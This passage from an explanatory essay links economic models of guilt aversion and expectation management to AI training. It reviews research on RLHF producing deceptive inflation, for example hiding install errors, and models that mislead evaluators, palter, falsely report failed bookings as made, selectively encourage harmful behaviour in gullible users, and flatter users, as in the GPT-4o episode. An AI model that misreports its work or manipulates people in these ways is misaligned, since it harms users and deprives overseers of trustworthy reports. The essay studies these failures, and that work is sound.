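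*Surprising Gifts* (Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner, 2015) extends the theory of guilt aversion to include the wish to surprise. In its dictator games, receivers' expectations strongly affected the gifts. According to a conference version of the paper, the correlation between expectations and gifts could be positive or negative, which obscured the effect in the aggregate. Givers also cared about what receivers knew of the intentions behind a surprise, so some of the pleasure of surprising them may come from a concern for image. In an experiment on contributions to a common pot, reported in *Public Goods Games and Psychological Utility* (2018), guilt aversion was widespread and appeared to matter more than the wish to surprise.

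Averages also include people who don't respond to expectations at all. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2015), in *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, analyse a game in which Bob never shares if his guilt sensitivity θ is 1 or less, however much Ann expects.

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, suggest that people feel guilty mainly about expectations they have encouraged. In their experiment with 280 students in Los Angeles, a giver first sent the receiver a message, which often contained a promise, and the receiver decided whether to continue. A computer then picked one of two random devices. The reliable device gave the giver a 5 in 6 chance of being able to pay, and the unreliable one a 1 in 6 chance. Both players learned which device they had, but at that stage only the giver learned whether she could pay. Full payment cost her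 $4 and gave the receiver $12.

This design changes what the receiver expects but not the giver's message or options. If the receiver trusts the giver to pay in full whenever possible, the receiver expects 10 dollars with the reliable device and 2 with the unreliable one. When able to pay, givers who had made a promise paid an average of 7.08 dollars with the reliable device and 6.48 with the unreliable one. Among givers who had sent another message or none, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

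This would explain why Ellingsen and colleagues found no effect, since none of their givers had promised anything. But the students chose whether to make a promise, and Ederer and Stremitzer acknowledge that those who did may have already been more prone to guilt. The effect is also small. A change of up to 8 dollars in what the receiver expected moved the average payment by 60 cents, and Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that a little under half of their subjects weren't guilt-averse. If guilt does depend on promises, the easiest way to avoid it is never to make any, and the traveller would have little reason to lower her driver's expectations.

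The dictators who left quietly hadn't promised anything either, yet 20 of the 61 in the ordinary game gave up a dollar to keep the receiver from finding out about it. They may have been protecting their image, or people may care more about whether someone knows he has lost out than about exactly how much he was hoping for. In the Swedish dictator game, every receiver knew that a giver had money to share, whatever the receiver had guessed. Either way, the evidence that people conceal a chance to give is stronger than the evidence that they try to lower how much the other person expects.

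### A learning agent with a guilt penalty

An artificial agent with a guilt penalty can run into the same low expectations. Nguyen and colleagues tested their agent, ToMAGA, mainly on the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. One version has these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
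| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent hunts stag | 40 each | Agent 0, partner 30 |
| Agent hunts hare | Agent 30, partner 0 | 20 each |

If both hunt stag or both hunt hare, neither gains by switching alone. Hunting hare is safer because its payoff is never below 20, and learners that maximize only their own payoff often settle on it.

ToMAGA keeps track of two probabilities. One, p, is its estimate of how likely its partner is to hunt stag. The other, q, is its estimate of how likely the partner thinks the agent is to do so, which makes it a second-order belief. From these it calculates the payoff that it thinks the partner expects:

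φ = 40pq + 30(1 − p)q + 20(1 − p)(1 − q)

Its reward is its own payoff minus θ · max(0, φ − partner's payoff).

Nguyen and colleagues show that a large enough penalty can remove the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. If the partner hunts hare, an agent that also hunts hare gets 20 and leaves the partner with 20, so it pays a penalty if φ is above 20. If it hunts stag instead, it gets nothing and the partner gets 30. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice when

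θ > 20 / (min(φ, 30) − 20)

θ has to be above 4 if φ is 25, and above 20 if φ is 21. If φ is 20 or less, no θ is large enough, because a partner who expects 20 or less isn't let down by getting 20. Nguyen and colleagues say that agents starting with such low estimates need to raise them during training.

Their result treats φ as fixed, however. If both agents always hunt hare and both know it, then p and q are zero and φ is 20. Nobody is let down, so neither agent has a reason to switch, and hunting hare together remains an equilibrium whatever θ is. The penalty can move the agents away from it only while they think their partners expect something better.

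In practice, the agents often learned to cooperate. With the payoffs above and θ = 200, ToMAGA agents cooperated more after 500 steps than guilt-averse agents that never updated q, especially when both started out unlikely to hunt stag. Updating q helps here because each time an agent hunts stag, it raises its estimate of what its partner expects, which increases the penalty for hunting hare later.

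Nguyen and colleagues also put agents on a grid of 16 squares, where they had to move to the stag or the hares to catch them. Agents trained only on their own payoff failed to cooperate even if they started near the stag. Agents that also disliked unequal payoffs learned to cooperate, as did both kinds of guilt-averse agent. When all the agents started near the hares, ToMAGA learned fastest. These results depend on the generous assumption that the agents find out at the end of each episode whether each of them was following a cooperative policy.

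Updating q can also reduce the penalty. After each round, ToMAGA's algorithm first updates the agent's beliefs and then calculates the guilt for that same round. If the agent hunted stag, q moves towards 1, and if it hunted hare, q moves towards 0:

new q = (1 − w) · old q + w · (1 for stag, 0 for hare)

The weight w is the agent's confidence in its ability to predict its partner. The algorithm calculates the penalty for hunting hare after the agent has lowered its estimate of what its partner expects of it. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether their agents exploit this, but the consequences follow from their equations.

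Suppose the agent is sure that its partner will hunt stag, q is 0.9 and w is 0.5. Before the round, φ is 36. If the agent hunts hare, q drops to 0.45 and φ to 18. The partner gets nothing, so the penalty is 18θ instead of 36θ. The smaller penalty doesn't give the agent a reason to defect here, because hunting stag with a reliable partner pays 40 and hunting hare pays only 30. It could matter in a game where defecting on a reliable partner pays more than cooperating. If hunting hare alone paid 50, and the agent remained sure of its partner, an agent with θ = 0.4 would score 35.6 for defecting under the full penalty and 42.8 under the halved one. Cooperating would score 40, so the order of the two steps would determine whether the agent defected.

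The order can also matter in the original stag hunt if the partner hunts hare. Suppose the agent is sure the partner will do so, q is 0.5, w is 0.5 and θ is 5. Before the round, φ is 25 and the threshold is 4, so the agent should hunt stag. But if it hunts hare, q falls to 0.25 and φ to 22.5. This reduces the penalty from 25 to 12.5, and the agent's reward is 7.5. Hunting stag would bring it nothing, so hunting hare is better. The true threshold here is 8, twice what the formula with a fixed φ gives. With the experiment's θ of 200 and the same w, the order would change the agent's best choice only if q were below 0.02.

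The penalty shrinks further as the agent gets better at predicting its partner, because correct predictions raise w. At w = 1, hunting hare once lowers q to zero and removes the penalty, even if the partner was counting on the agent and got nothing. Mehta and Shah's penalty doesn't depend on beliefs, so the agent can't avoid it by lowering expectations.

Calculating the guilt before updating the beliefs would restore the full penalty for that round. But the agent would still start the next round with a lower q, so letting its partner down again would bring a smaller penalty. An agent that planned several rounds ahead could therefore have a reason to disappoint its partner early on. This would be true even if the partner's expectations stayed the same, because the penalty depends only on the agent's estimate of them.

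## Avoiding disappointment by modest claims and softened news

A developer who wants an agent to avoid letting people down can leave guilt out of the reward and score the agent on how satisfied its users are. Suppose the score is

what the user thinks she got − what she expected

and an assistant has finished 6 of 10 tasks for a user who expected 8, so it scores −2. Finishing 2 more tasks would raise the score to zero. So would telling her at the outset to expect only 6, or telling her afterwards that 8 are finished when only 6 are. She gets more work done only in the first case.

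Like the objective of surprising her, this score rewards the assistant for promising less, even when it would not have disappointed her otherwise. Lowering her expectation works only before she sees the result, and the assistant can't soften its report until it has something to report.

### Promising less

Lowering expectations can be honest. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlights sentences asking for a meeting. In pretests, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint them. They tried three ways of preparing people: a gauge showing the 50% accuracy, examples of how the assistant classifies sentences, and a slider for trading missed requests against false alarms.

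In the first experiment, with 116 participants after exclusions, people who saw the gauge expected the assistant's accuracy to be about 12 percentage points lower than people who didn't see it did. They still expected it to be right more than half the time, even though they had just seen the true figure.

In the second experiment, 325 people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. One version missed 8 requests and raised 2 false alarms, and the other missed 2 and raised 8. Among users of the version that missed more requests, those given one of the three preparations were more satisfied than those given none (4.43 against 3.86 on a seven-point scale) and more willing to accept the assistant (5.23 against 4.56). Preparation made no significant difference with the other version, and it had no significant effect on acceptance when the two versions were combined. Prepared users were no faster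 or more accurate with their emails.

Kocielnik and colleagues think preparation made no difference to the version with more false alarms because that version disappointed hardly anyone. Its users rated its accuracy 13 points higher than users of the other version rated theirs, probably because ignoring a wrong highlight is easier than finding a missed request. This explanation is plausible, but preparation had an effect in only one of the two versions, and only the slider had a clearly significant effect on acceptance by itself. The slider also made people feel more in control, so lower expectations may not be the whole explanation.

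Advice to designers now recommends this kind of candour. Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations* acknowledges that people may trust a prediction less if they are told it could be wrong, but adds that they may use the product more in the long term because they are less likely to trust it too much and be disappointed.

Modest claims are often accurate. When users expect 75% from a system that achieves 50%, an agent whose objective is satisfied users and an agent whose objective is well-informed users would both tell them to expect less. Once users expect 50%, the second agent would stop, but the first would gain by lowering their expectations further, to 25%.

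### Attracting users and pleasing them

Promising less could also backfire. According to what psychologists call assimilation theory, people tend to see what they expect to see, so high expectations improve their impression of a product. Contrast theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that people judge a product by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. A simple formula allows for both effects:

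rating = (1 − a) · result + (a − k) · expectation

Here a is the weight of the expectation in the user's impression of the result, and k is the weight of the expectation when she then subtracts it from that impression. With a = 0.25 and k = 0.5, a result of 6 gets a rating of 2.5 if she expected 8 and 3.5 if she expected 4. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.25, the same expectations give ratings of 5 and 4, so the agent should promise more. In the satisfaction score at the start of this section k is 1, so promising less raises the score whenever a is below 1.

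*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) compared the two theories by giving participants different descriptions of the same travel-booking agent. Participants thought they were chatting with a bot, but customer-support workers typed the replies without knowing which description each participant had read. Some read that the bot was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, which suggest low competence. Others read that it was modelled on a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive.

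In the first study, with 140 participants, people who had read a low-competence description of the agent were more willing to keep using it than people who had read an impressive one (4.25 against 3.42 on a five-point scale). They also found it easier to use and were more willing to cooperate with it, though an analysis of the chats' wording found no significant differences. People who had read an impressive description weren't disappointed on average, since they rated the agent's usability 0.5 points higher after the chat than they had forecast. The increase was 1.6 points for people who had expected little.

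By contrast, people cooperated more readily with an agent described as warm and talked to it for longer, which fits assimilation theory better. Warmth had no significant effect, however, on whether they wanted to keep using the agent.

A second study, with 120 participants, compared five descriptions of increasing competence. Willingness to keep using the agent was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler, 3.45 as a recent graduate and 3.35 as a trained professional. People who had used the agent without any description thought it was about as competent as a recent graduate. Since the least accurate description received the highest rating and the most accurate received one of the lowest, an agent that learned from these ratings would greatly understate its competence.

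Low-competence descriptions, such as calling an agent a toddler, please the people who use it but make others less interested in trying it. In a third study, 80 people read a description of an agent without using it. Their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the high-competence descriptions and 1.5 for the low-competence ones.

Which of these matters more depends on how the developer combines the ratings. Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement. A bold one attracts 600 users who give an average rating of 3.4, and a modest one attracts 300 who give an average of 4.2. The modest advertisement has the higher average, but the bold one has the higher total, 2,040 against 1,260. An agent could do better still by advertising boldly and then lowering expectations as soon as people sign up. If all 600 then gave 4.2, the total would be 2,520 and the average would match the modest advertisement's.

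Khadpe and colleagues suggest that designers could do much the same by advertising an agent as highly competent, then having it tell users at the start of the conversation that it is still learning and ask for patience. They didn't test this, and it would work only if the reference belief is what users expect after that introduction, not what the advertisement led them to expect. It is also hard to see how both descriptions could be accurate.

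Both sets of experiments predate ChatGPT, and the travel chats were short. People who use chatbots every day have their own experience to go by, so a one-line description probably affects them less than it affected the participants in 2020. But an assistant can still tell them what to expect from a particular task, where they may have little else to go on.

Understating what an agent can do also affects how people use it. If the assistant that can finish 6 tasks persuades its user that it can manage only 3, she may give it only 3 and do the other 7 herself.

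### The doctor who cares about fear

After a result is known, an agent can still affect what people believe about it. Economists have studied this problem with doctors in mind, such as a doctor who might prescribe a milder treatment to spare a patient anxiety. In *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) asked how much a policy maker should tell an ill-informed citizen whose beliefs affect his well-being. They showed that a utility function derived only from people's choices can't answer the question.

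Kőszegi, in *Emotional Agency* (2006), adds a treatment decision. In his model, the doctor wants exactly what the patient wants, so the trouble doesn't come from any conflict of interest. The patient's utility is

w · (the health he expects) + (1 − w) · (the health he gets)

where w is the importance of his feelings. When a patient makes his own decisions, w has no effect on them, because the choice that gives him the best prospects also gives him the most hope. A doctor who knows more than he does can raise his hopes without improving his health, so w does affect what she tells him.

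Suppose there are three equally likely diagnoses, with these effects on health:

| Diagnosis | Aggressive treatment | Gentle treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 100 | 60 |
| Middling | 40 | 50 |
| Poor | −100 | 0 |

The doctor should, on medical grounds, recommend aggressive treatment only when the diagnosis is good. If patients think she does this, those who hear "aggressive" expect 100, and those who hear "gentle" expect 25, the average of 50 and 0.

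If w is one half, the right advice gives a patient with the middling diagnosis a health of 50 and an expectation of 25, so his utility is 37.5. If the doctor recommends aggressive treatment instead, his health falls to 40 but his expectation rises to 100, so his utility is 70. A kind doctor who wants to maximize the patient's utility therefore gives him the wrong advice.

Patients who understand this will expect less. They now take aggressive treatment to mean a good or middling diagnosis, so they expect 70, and gentle treatment to mean a poor one, so they expect 0. The doctor still recommends aggressive treatment for the middling diagnosis, because the patient's utility would be 55 with it and 25 without it. She doesn't recommend it for the poor diagnosis, because it would do too much harm.

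Average health has fallen from 50 to about 47. Average expectations have fallen by the same amount, because what patients expect is right on average. They end up with worse health and less hope than if the doctor had ignored their feelings. In this example, the doctor gives accurate advice if w is below about 12%, so the patients who care most about their feelings get the worst advice.

A doctor who recommends aggressive treatment can't soften the news by adding that the case is only moderate. She can't prove her diagnosis, and if such reassurance made patients feel better, she would give it to everyone who got the same recommendation. Patients therefore learn nothing from her beyond the recommendation.

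Kőszegi also considers cases where the informed party makes the decision, such as army commanders deciding whether to defend a city. If withdrawing would reveal how weak the army is, they may defend the city when they should give it up. The soldiers guess why, so morale suffers anyway. The distortion can be so large that the army would do better if the commanders committed to always withdrawing, whatever they knew.

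The doctor gives nearly perfect advice when the wrong treatment would be very harmful. She also has no reason to distort her advice when the best treatment doesn't depend on how ill the patient is, because the advice then reveals nothing frightening. A binding rule to recommend whatever is best for health would remove the distortion completely, but such a rule is hard to write in advance for cases that depend on the doctor's judgment.

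All this assumes that patients account for the doctor's incentive to mislead them. If they take her advice at face value, a patient who hears "aggressive" still expects 100. The doctor gives the same recommendations, so average health is still about 47, but average expectations are now 75. Being misled makes the patients better off by their own utility function. A developer who scored an assistant on how people felt just after its report would see the score go up.

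The score might fall again later, because a patient who has heard a softened prognosis expects more from the treatment. If the developer waits and compares the outcome with that expectation, the patient's disappointment will be greater. An agent therefore gains most from softening the news when people rate it immediately.

### What silence tells the patient

Suppose a doctor won't lie to her patient but can choose whether to show him a test result. The result is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and there is no treatment to choose. She only wants him to feel as hopeful as possible.

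If he knows that she has the result, she can't hide a bad one by keeping quiet. She would certainly show him a 100, so he would take silence to mean a result below 100. She would then do better to show him a 99 as well, then a 98, and so on down the scale. Caplin and Leahy proved this full-disclosure result for two possible states, and Kőszegi extended it to a continuous range.

The doctor can hide a bad result if she might not have it yet, because doctors who are still waiting can't prove that they are. Suppose half of all doctors are still waiting. They are silent whatever the result will be, so their patients' results average 50. A doctor with a bad result can stay silent too, like the guilt-averse adviser who claims not to know. In equilibrium, doctors withhold any result below about 41, and a patient who hears nothing correctly expects about 41 on average. If 90% of doctors had the result,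 they would withhold only results below about 24, because silence would be stronger evidence of a bad result.

In one of Kőszegi's equilibria where the patient must also choose a treatment, the doctor reveals good news and very bad news but hides some of the news in between. A patient who wrongly thinks he is well might choose a treatment that seriously harms him, and she would rather frighten him than allow that. If the mistake would do him little harm, she withholds the news to spare his feelings.

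The same reasoning applies to a coding assistant that can show its user the test results but can't prove that it never ran the tests. If she knows it always runs them, she can take a report without results as a sign that a test failed. If it sometimes skips them, she can infer less from a missing result, and the assistant can hide a failed test by leaving out the result.

### Language models trained to be warm

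Developers often want chatbots to sound kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether training chatbots to sound this way makes them less accurate. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in the style of a close and supportive friend without changing the facts. They then trained five language models to imitate the rewritten replies and compared each one with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

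The original models answered 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract.

The gap was larger when users seemed to need comfort, reaching 11.9 points when they said they were sad. It was 11 points when they stated a false belief, such as London being the capital of France, and fell to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

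*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but one trained to be warm might start by calling coughing an interesting response.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether warmth itself was responsible:

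- They trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Errors ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.
- The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.
- The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.
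- The warm models gave shorter answers, but allowing for length left an increase of 7.0 points.
- Asking two of the original models to be warm, without any extra training, also raised their error rates, though by less and not as consistently.

The cold training is the most convincing of these checks because it shows that retraining on these conversations does not by itself cause the same damage.

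The experiment shows that the style the models learned comes with more errors. It doesn't show that the models had an incentive to please anybody, because they learned by imitating examples and nothing in this training rewarded them for making a user happy.

An incentive may still have played a part earlier in training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from human writing that warm people tend to soften the truth, or may have learned this link in earlier training, if the people rating their answers preferred warmth to accuracy. In the second case, warmth training would bring out a habit that the earlier rewards had created. One could test this by giving the same warmth training to models never trained on human ratings.

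Warm models' additional mistakes on trivia questions are also hard to explain as kindness, since there is no bad news to soften when someone asks where a fashion designer was born. Softened news is a better explanation for the larger gap when users are sad, because the model then has the user's feelings to protect.

The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026). It is unclear how far the finding applies to current chatbots, because all five models date from 2024 and, as Ibrahim and colleagues accept, commercial developers may have training methods that balance warmth and accuracy better. They also note that they tested only questions with clear answers, so the problem could be worse in conversations about personal matters.

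A reply can be kind without distorting the facts. The models were trained on rewritten replies that were supposed to be warm and keep every fact, and the researchers checked a sample of 50 to confirm this. If the rest were as faithful, the models became less accurate by imitating text that was both warm and accurate. The problem would then be what they generalised from the examples, and a developer might be able to prevent it by also training them on warm replies that correct a sad user's mistake.

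In Kőszegi's model, a doctor can't comfort a patient without raising his expectations, because the patient's feelings depend only on the health he expects. A real doctor can also comfort a patient by giving him time, explaining what happens next or promising to be there, none of which requires him to think he is healthier than he is. One can check whether a doctor's gentleness misleads patients by asking them afterwards what they think their diagnosis is and comparing their accuracy with that of a blunt doctor's patients.

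A satisfaction score doesn't include that check. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, participants in a study published in *Science* preferred flattering chatbots to candid ones even when the flattering ones gave bad advice.

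## Raising an evaluator's opinion to gain approval

Developers measure whether people like a chatbot's answers and also train chatbots on those judgements, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a common version, people pick which of two outputs from a system they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, then trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

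RLHF gives the system an approval objective, because an evaluator can only judge what she thinks happened. If an assistant tells her it fixed a bug and she believes it, she will like the answer even if the bug is still there.

### Return as the evaluator believes it to be

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this into a formal model. A system passes through a sequence of states s, and its true return G(s) is the total reward that the sequence deserves by the evaluator's own standards. If she could see everything, she would prefer s to another sequence s′ with probability

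σ(β · (G(s) − G(s′)))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably she picks the better sequence. With enough comparisons, the developer can work out the difference in return between any two sequences. That is all he needs to find the best policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

In practice she sees only part of what happened, such as a log or a final message, and has to guess the rest. The return she believes in is

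G_obs(s) = the average of G over everything she thinks may have happened, given what she saw

If the developer assumes the evaluator saw everything, training maximizes the average of G_obs instead of the average of G. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects methods that train a system directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

For any sequence, the overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G) and the underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything a policy does and compare the result with a policy that is truly best:

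- A policy shows deceptive inflation if the evaluator overestimates it more and its believed return is higher.
- A policy shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates it less but its true return is lower. The agent pays a real cost to look good, like a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

Their main theorem assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise. Under this assumption, a policy that maximizes believed return but not true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that maximizes true return but not believed return.

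The proof uses the fact that the gap between a policy's believed and true return equals the evaluator's average overestimation minus their average underestimation. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher believed return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so its gap is wider. The gap can widen only if overestimation rises, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation falls, which is overjustification.

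Believed and true returns agree on average if the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about what she can't see, so the theorem doesn't imply that RLHF always goes wrong. Few evaluators meet both conditions, however.

### Hiding errors and proving success

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a user's computer, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the drivers. A successful installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages. Suppose the evaluator minds a hidden failure slightly more than a visible one, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points.

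She sees only the log. If it mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers (a return of 1) or hidden a failure (a return of −5). If she thinks these equally likely, she values the silent log at −2. With a 50% chance that the installation works, the assistant's options are:

| After installing the drivers | True return | Believed return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
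| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy installs CUDA and leaves any errors visible, but RLHF selects a policy that hides them, which is an example of deceptive inflation. The installation fails half the time, and the evaluator then values the outcome at −2 when it is worth −5, so she overestimates the policy by 1.5 on average. The assistant would leave errors visible only if she thought a silent log had more than a five in six chance of hiding a failure.

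A more suspicious evaluator can instead lead to overjustification. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and she is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which has a true return of 1, but she would value that at −4.4. She would value hiding errors at about −2.9 and installing openly at −2.5, which is also its true return. RLHF therefore selects the open installation, even though it will probably fail, because when she sees the failure she knows the assistant hasn't hidden one. The true return is 3.5 lower than if the assistant had stopped after the drivers.

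In another example, the assistant can install a package whose log stays empty if the installation succeeds. Success is worth 5, failure is worth -1, and each has a 50% chance. The assistant can also print a long log that proves success, but this annoys the user and lowers the return by 1. If the evaluator is 90% sure that an empty log means success, the assistant gains the most approval by doing nothing, which also leaves the log empty. Its believed return is then 4.5, compared with 1.75 for attempting the installation without the long log. If she is only 10% sure, the assistant attempts the installation and prints the long log.

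Lang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of simulated evaluators like these. The resulting policies switched from one behaviour to another almost exactly where the theory predicted.

These assistants can change what the log shows, but they never tell the evaluator anything. Lang and colleagues leave out systems that report on their own work, such as one that manages somebody's savings and falsely says they are growing. A chatbot can report on its own work in every reply, so it has more ways to raise its believed return than the model includes.

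### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. The researchers used two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

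For the questions, they trained the model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

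They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
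| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The evaluators used all their time on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. At least 71% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF in each of the three comparisons, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people either.

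Before RLHF, the model that answered questions already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the evidence it invented was more convincing, and it no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

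Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether their outputs were correct. These models were right more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the damage came from the gap between the reward and the truth, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Claims that ignore what the model believes

A wrong answer after RLHF could be an honest mistake if training has confused the model about the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Machine Bullshit* by comparing what models claim with what they believe. The title takes the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth.

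In their main experiment, a shopping assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a particular feature. The customer sees only the prices, and the assistant may or may not know whether the cheapest product has the feature. The researchers compared a small language model, Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF that rewarded it for the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often each version claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

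| What the assistant knows | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question and measured the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated an index:

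1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

The index is near 0 for an honest model and also for one that always says the opposite of what it believes, because in both cases the model's claims depend on its beliefs. It is 1 for a model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The model still had a fairly accurate idea of which products had the feature, but this affected what it told the customer much less than before.

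After RLHF, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues give as a 48% increase. The replies also contained more paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as when a salesman mentions a fund's past returns but not its risks. A reply that paltered lowered the value customers got from their decisions by 0.49 on the researchers' scale before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards, when it did more harm than an unsupported claim. A rule against false statements would therefore not cover the most harmful tactic they measured.

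The figures for paltering are less certain than those for false claims about features. Another language model labelled the replies, and people who labelled a sample agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The false claims are easier to check because the researchers set the facts themselves.

### Finding the users who can be influenced

An AI system usually has no information about the individual paid evaluators who rate it, so it can learn only what works on evaluators in general. But a chatbot's users tell it about themselves, and many also rate its replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

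A language model played the users, in place of real people, and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated sixteenth and away from the worst-rated sixteenth. The chatbot started as a version of Llama-3-8B that its developer had trained to be safe. It behaved well at first in nearly all of the settings, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

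In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say it had made the booking. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the trip was a good idea, which made the user want less from the chatbot, much as the traveller lowered her driver's expectations.

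In another setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drug use or violence. At first, every user gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the chatbot learned to encourage it. Williams and colleagues then made only some users respond this way, and added notes about the user's character to each conversation. Even when 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the notes and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

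The notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognise. But the chatbot learned even faster when the notes gave only a favourite colour, which was red for users who rewarded encouragement and blue for the rest. In another version, all users started with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart as they talked. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded them and in 20% of conversations with those who didn't.

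Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the experiment are unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always failed, and the researchers' prompts determined what the simulated users liked. The experiment therefore can't measure how often real users would teach a chatbot to behave this way, but it shows that a small minority of users is enough if the chatbot can recognise them.

### The GPT-4o update

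Ratings from ChatGPT users helped train an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

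The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

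The episode shows that a developer can unintentionally make a model more sycophantic and release it without noticing. It's weaker evidence about the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison that isolates that effect.

The experiments don't show how sycophantic today's models are either. The trained models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest had 27 billion parameters, so the error rates above may be far from those of the systems people now use. A good score on a sycophancy test wouldn't be enough to rule out the behavior. Williams and colleagues ran two such tests on their chatbots and found that training often hardly changed the scores. When the therapy chatbot targeted only 2% of users, it scored the same as the original model.

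### Does the system aim at the evaluator's belief?

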